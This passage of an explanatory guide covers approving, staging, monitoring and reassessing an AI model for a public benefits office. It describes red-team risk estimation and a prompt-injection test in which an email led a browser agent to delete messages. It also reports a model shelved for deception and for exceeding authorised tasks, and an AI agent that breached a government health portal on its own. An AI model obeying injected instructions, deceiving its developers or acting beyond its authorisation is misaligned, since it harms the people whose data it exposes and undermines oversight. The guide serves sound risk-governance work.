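Agencies have hardly used waivers, which they must justify and publish. The one waiver FedScoop describes covered a tool that the Department of Energy didn't class as high-impact. Reclassifying a tool or calling it a pilot attracts less attention than a waiver. Some reclassifications are surely correct, since a search tool that nobody relies on for decisions doesn't need an appeals process. But the phrase "principal basis" is open to interpretation. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that the federal personnel office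 thinks AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably isn't high-impact, although OMB's list includes pre-employment screening. A benefits office could make the same argument about an assistant that only proposes decisions.

Agencies fill in these inventories themselves. A blank field may mean that a safeguard is missing or only that nobody recorded it, and a completed field doesn't prove that the safeguard works. The benefits office can still learn from them. It should keep the old rating and its reasons on file whenever it lowers a rating, and give every pilot an end date.

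### Setting out the case for approval

The risk owner can't read every test log before signing. An assurance case reduces the logs to an argument that someone else can check. It contains a *claim* about the assistant, the *evidence*, and the *argument* that connects the two. It should also list the *doubts*, which specialists call defeaters, or reasons the claim might be false even if all the evidence is accurate.

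For example, the office claims that attackers will expose about 4 records a year. In its tests, 12 of 600 attacks (2%) succeeded, and it assumes that attackers will make 200 attempts a year and expose one record per success. An obvious objection is that they may make more than 200 attempts.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote out a complete case for an imaginary developer. (A safety case is an assurance case about safety.) The developer's AI could help a novice cause large-scale harm, and the developer claims that its safeguards keep the added risk below a threshold. The method turns the red team's effort into an estimate of harm:

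1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask.
2. Red-teamers try to get answers, and the developer records how long each of them takes.
3. The developer adds time for obstacles that it tests separately, such as getting a new account after a ban.
4. Experts estimate how many people will try each year, how long they will persist and how much damage a success would do.
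5. The developer calculates the risk with the AI and without it, and subtracts.

The risk in each case is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage per success, f(t) describes how much time attackers invest, and p(t) is the chance of success after t days. Safeguards change p(t). Suppose that r requests take r/Q days with an unprotected AI, and that evading the safeguards takes E(r) more. Then

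p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

so the attacker needs E(r) extra days to reach the same chance of success.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker needs 200 answers and can use 10 a day, so the attack takes 20 days. The red team finds that evading the safeguards adds 80 days. Of 100 people who try each year, 60 would persist for 20 days but only 5 for 100 days, and one in five of those who finish succeeds. The safeguards then cut successes from 12 a year to 1. If 0.4 people a year would have succeeded without any AI, the AI with its safeguards adds 0.6 successes a year. But if someone published a trick that cut the evasion time from 80 days to 8, perhaps 50 people a year would finish and 10 would succeed.

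In Clymer and colleagues' example, an imaginary developer keeps its red team working after launch and promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the estimated risk is heading for the threshold. In one simulation, all the safeguards suddenly failed and the risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a month was soon enough. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month deadline arbitrary and their risk model a toy with highly uncertain inputs. Much of the evidence in the developer's case is simply "expert assessment".

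The benefits office could use this method for the fraud group, which has to invest months and will give up if the work doesn't pay. The method suits the data thief poorly, because one letter can expose a record within seconds, and Clymer and colleagues say that such a case is hard to make when a few requests can do significant harm. If the detector failed completely, a month's delay would expose about 3 records with the permission limit in place and about 1,700 without it, so the limit gives the office time to react.

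### A case for the benefits office

Suppose the pilot went as the office hoped. The office's main claim could then be that, until the March red-team result expires at the end of September, version 4 of the assistant is acceptable for proposing decisions on the kinds of application the office has tested. Four smaller claims would have to support it:

| Claim | Evidence (invented) | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
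| The assistant reduces wrongful refusals | 78 in the pilot, against 117 without the assistant | Caseworkers may have checked more carefully because reviewers were watching |
| Attackers will expose few records | 12 of 600 test attacks asked for a stranger's record, and the database rejected all 12 requests | Attempts may rise a hundredfold |
| The office can justify the risk to each person who bears it | The assistant can't see addresses, and caseworkers decide second-language applications without its proposals | Another group may be doing badly that nobody thought to check |
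| The office will notice trouble and stop in time | Staff switched the assistant off within ten minutes in two drills | Only one person regularly reads the logs |

The office could remove the last doubt by training a second person, which would take an afternoon. The risk owner has to knowingly accept the doubt about attempts because the office can't remove it. The main reason to accept it is the permission limit.

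### Doubts that the writers of a case miss

The project team will probably write the case, and a team that wants approval tends to collect evidence in favour of it. Putting a number on the team's confidence doesn't fix this. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate such numbers to create an illusion of rigour. It recommends recording the reasons and assumptions behind each doubt, above all when the team dismisses it. If the office records that it dismissed a hundredfold rise in attacks because "fraud figures have been stable for years", a reviewer can see that those figures predate the assistant.

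A long argument requires high confidence in each of its parts. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined a fragment of an argument with seven parts, all of which had to be true. To be 95% confident in the whole, they needed to be 99.3% confident in each part, which they think would be very hard to achieve in practice. If the benefits office were 90% sure of each of its four claims, and the claims were independent, it could be only 66% sure of them all. Two separate lines of support can make a claim more certain, which is another reason to have both a detector and a permission limit. Barrett and colleagues also found that trying to estimate confidence improved the case, even where the estimates were doubtful.

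External reviewers can find weaknesses in a safety argument that its writers missed. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of Google DeepMind's published argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. One step in the argument was that the model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to cause such harm, because ordinary oversight stops everyone else. The reviewers responded with the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, in which a single faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any stealth. The failure shows that one change can get through ordinary checks and cause enormous damage, although it was an accident and so doesn't show that a saboteur would have escaped notice.

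The reviewers also found that DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm", and they couldn't tell whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment. They praised DeepMind for publishing an argument clear enough to criticise. The review took six people about a day a week for three months. The benefits office may not be able to afford that, but it could pay one outsider to spend two weeks looking for reasons to refuse deployment.

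*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) offers a more standard procedure. The assessor sets out who is responsible for what at each stage, interviews those people, compares the system with a list of good practices and recommends improvements. The researchers tried it on a public agency's tool for allocating housing support, a task similar to the benefits office's work, and found problems specific to that tool. The evidence is preliminary because the researchers who designed the procedure also ran the trials. An outside assessor may also lack access to important data, and isn't entirely independent if they hope for the office's next contract.

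### Approving in stages

The risk owner doesn't have to choose between a full launch and none. An approval can name the users, tasks and permissions it covers, and say what evidence the office needs before it extends any of them. An invented plan might look like this:

| Stage | Users and applications | What the assistant may do | Before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 caseworkers, typed applications | Check for missing pages, with no access to records | Three months without a serious fault |
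| 2 | Pilot with randomly assigned applications | Open the applicant's own record, without the address, and propose a decision | Fewer wrongful refusals, and a completed red-team test |
| 3 | All caseworkers, typed applications | The same | Six months of stable results, and a new red-team test |
| 4 | Handwritten applications as well | The same | Applicants who write by hand do no worse than before |

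From stage 2 on, the permissions stay the same while the number of users and the range of applications grow. If the assistant also got a new tool at stage 3, the office couldn't easily tell which change had caused a new problem.

Like the pilot, small stages reveal little about attacks. If stage 1 covered 5% of applications and attracted 5% of the 200 yearly attempts, the office should expect two or three attempts in three months. Even if one attack in five worked, there would be about a 60% chance that none would succeed in that time. Attackers may also ignore a small trial and wait for the full launch. The office should therefore judge whether it is safe to expand from red-team results, not from a first stage without incidents.

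Anthropic has expanded access to its browser agent in stages since 2025. The agent reads web pages and can click, type and fill in forms, which exposes it to prompt injection. In one of the company's tests, before safeguards were in place, the agent deleted messages after an email told it to do so for security reasons. In August 2025 the company opened a preview to 1,000 subscribers of its Max plan. It blocked the agent from some kinds of website, including financial services, and made it ask before taking risky actions such as purchases.

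| Date | Stage | Attack success rate in Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Preview for 1,000 subscribers | 23.6% without the new safeguards, 11.2% with them |
| November 2025 | All Max subscribers, with Claude Opus 4.5 | About 1% with safeguards |
| May 2026 | Test with Opus 4.8 | 31.5% without safeguards, 0.5% with them |
| September 2026 | Test with Fable 5.1 | None of 1,100 attempts with the strongest safeguards |

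The company said at the November stage that even 1% was still a meaningful risk, and it opened the agent to its other paid plans in December 2025. The tests changed from stage to stage, so the figures don't form a single trend. The rate without safeguards was higher in May 2026 than at the start, probably because the attacks had improved.

Limiting the preview made sense, because 11.2% of attacks on the agent succeeded, far too many for general use. But total harm can rise even as the success rate falls if the number of users grows. If each user met one attack a year, 1,000 users at an 11.2% success rate would suffer 112 successful attacks, while a million users at 0.5% would suffer 5,000.

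### Refusing a release

Approving a deployment in stages protects people only if approval can be refused. OpenAI planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October 2026 but shelved it in September. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Reuters, the model showed more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks.

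OpenAI gave up a planned launch of a flagship product, which is good evidence that its standards can stop a release. It is weaker evidence that the standards are strict enough, because OpenAI was judging its own model and outsiders can't see how narrowly other models passed. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so refusing one version delayed the product line by weeks but didn't end it. If the benefits office refuses version 4, it should write down which claim failed and what version 5 would have to show. Otherwise the project team may resubmit much the same system to a more sympathetic director.

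### Watching for reasons to stop

An approval relies on a forecast of how the assistant will perform, so the office has to check whether the forecast was right. Wrongful refusals are too rare to reveal a change quickly, but the office could track misread incomes instead. If the assistant misreads 2% of incomes and staff check a random 1,000 each month, they should expect to find about 20 errors. The office could suspend the assistant's proposals if staff found 32 or more, which would happen by chance in less than 1% of months if the error rate were still 2%. If the rate had doubled to 4%, staff would find at least 32 errors in about nine months out of ten.

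To detect attacks, the office can count the requests for strangers' records that the database rejects. It expects four a year. At that rate, three or more in one month would happen by chance only about once in 17 years, so the office could suspend record lookups if that happened. If attempts rose a hundredfold, the count would reach three within about three days. The count wouldn't reveal a thief who applied in a victim's name. To catch that, the office could respond to each application by writing to the address it already has on file for the person named.

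The office should also plant a few wrong proposals to see whether caseworkers still catch them, and correct each one before it affects an applicant. If caseworkers went from catching four in five wrong proposals to catching three in five, wrongful refusals would double even if the assistant had not changed.

Suspending the assistant also does harm, because the office expects about 8 more wrongful refusals a week without it. That harm is small enough to justify a few days' pause on a strong warning, but too large to justify staying paused for months over a false alarm. The office can also switch off only the lookups and keep the check for missing pages. Any senior caseworker on duty should be able to suspend the assistant, but only the risk owner should be able to restart it. The office must also keep enough trained staff to work without the assistant, or people will be afraid to suspend it.

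Agencies have to withdraw some tools permanently. Homeland Security's immigration agency has retired its "Hurricane Score", which it had used since 2019 to rate how likely people were to abscond while their immigration cases continued. An outside expert guessed to FedScoop that the tool hadn't helped as intended, but the agency hasn't explained why it retired the score, so other agencies could try a similar tool without learning from this one.

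### What reopens the assessment

OMB requires agencies to plan a reassessment after any "significant modification". It defines this as a change to the AI, or to the context in which people use it, that makes earlier evaluations misleading. For the benefits office, the list might include:

| Event | What the office does |
|---|---|
| The vendor replaces the language model | Repeats the ordinary tests and the red-team test |
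| Someone publishes an attack that works on similar assistants | Tries it the same day, and suspends lookups if it works |
| The assistant gets a new tool, such as sending email | Rewrites the threat model and tests the tool before switching it on |
| The housing department wants to use the assistant | Starts a new impact analysis, because different people are at risk |
| The office loses a quarter of its caseworkers | Measures again how many wrong proposals they catch |

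The last event is easy to miss because the software stays the same. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, attributes the description in the title to an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture. If an office approved an assistant because a caseworker would check every proposal, the approval no longer holds once nobody has time to check.

Some of the rechecking can follow fixed rules. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) scores a system's security controls from 0 to 3, using records such as configuration files and scan results. Software turns those scores into ratings for particular kinds of attack, so an office could rerun the assessment after every update. When the researchers strengthened one set of controls across five open-source projects, the overall scores improved, but the worst-case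 rating stayed the same because other controls were still missing. The office should therefore check both the overall score and the worst-case rating after an update. The method doesn't estimate how many attackers a system will face.

### An incident reported three months late

Monitoring by the office won't reveal everything, because the vendor may be the first to know about an incident. In June 2026 one of OpenAI's own agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, although no outsider had turned it against the portal. The government didn't hear about the breach until September, Information Age reported.

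The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". For about three months, the people responsible for the portal had no warning that they should close the gap or look for similar intrusions. Even if no patient was harmed, the government was lucky, because it couldn't act on a breach it didn't know about.

The benefits office's contract should require the vendor to report any unexpected access within a day, even if the vendor thinks it harmless, because the vendor can't tell whether a record belongs to someone in hiding. If the vendor reported nothing for three months, about 500 people would be unaware that their records had leaked with detection alone, compared with about one with both detection and the permission limit. The office should also add a row to its threat model for the assistant exceeding its instructions with no attacker involved. The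 permission limit also works in that case, since it applies whatever prompted the request.
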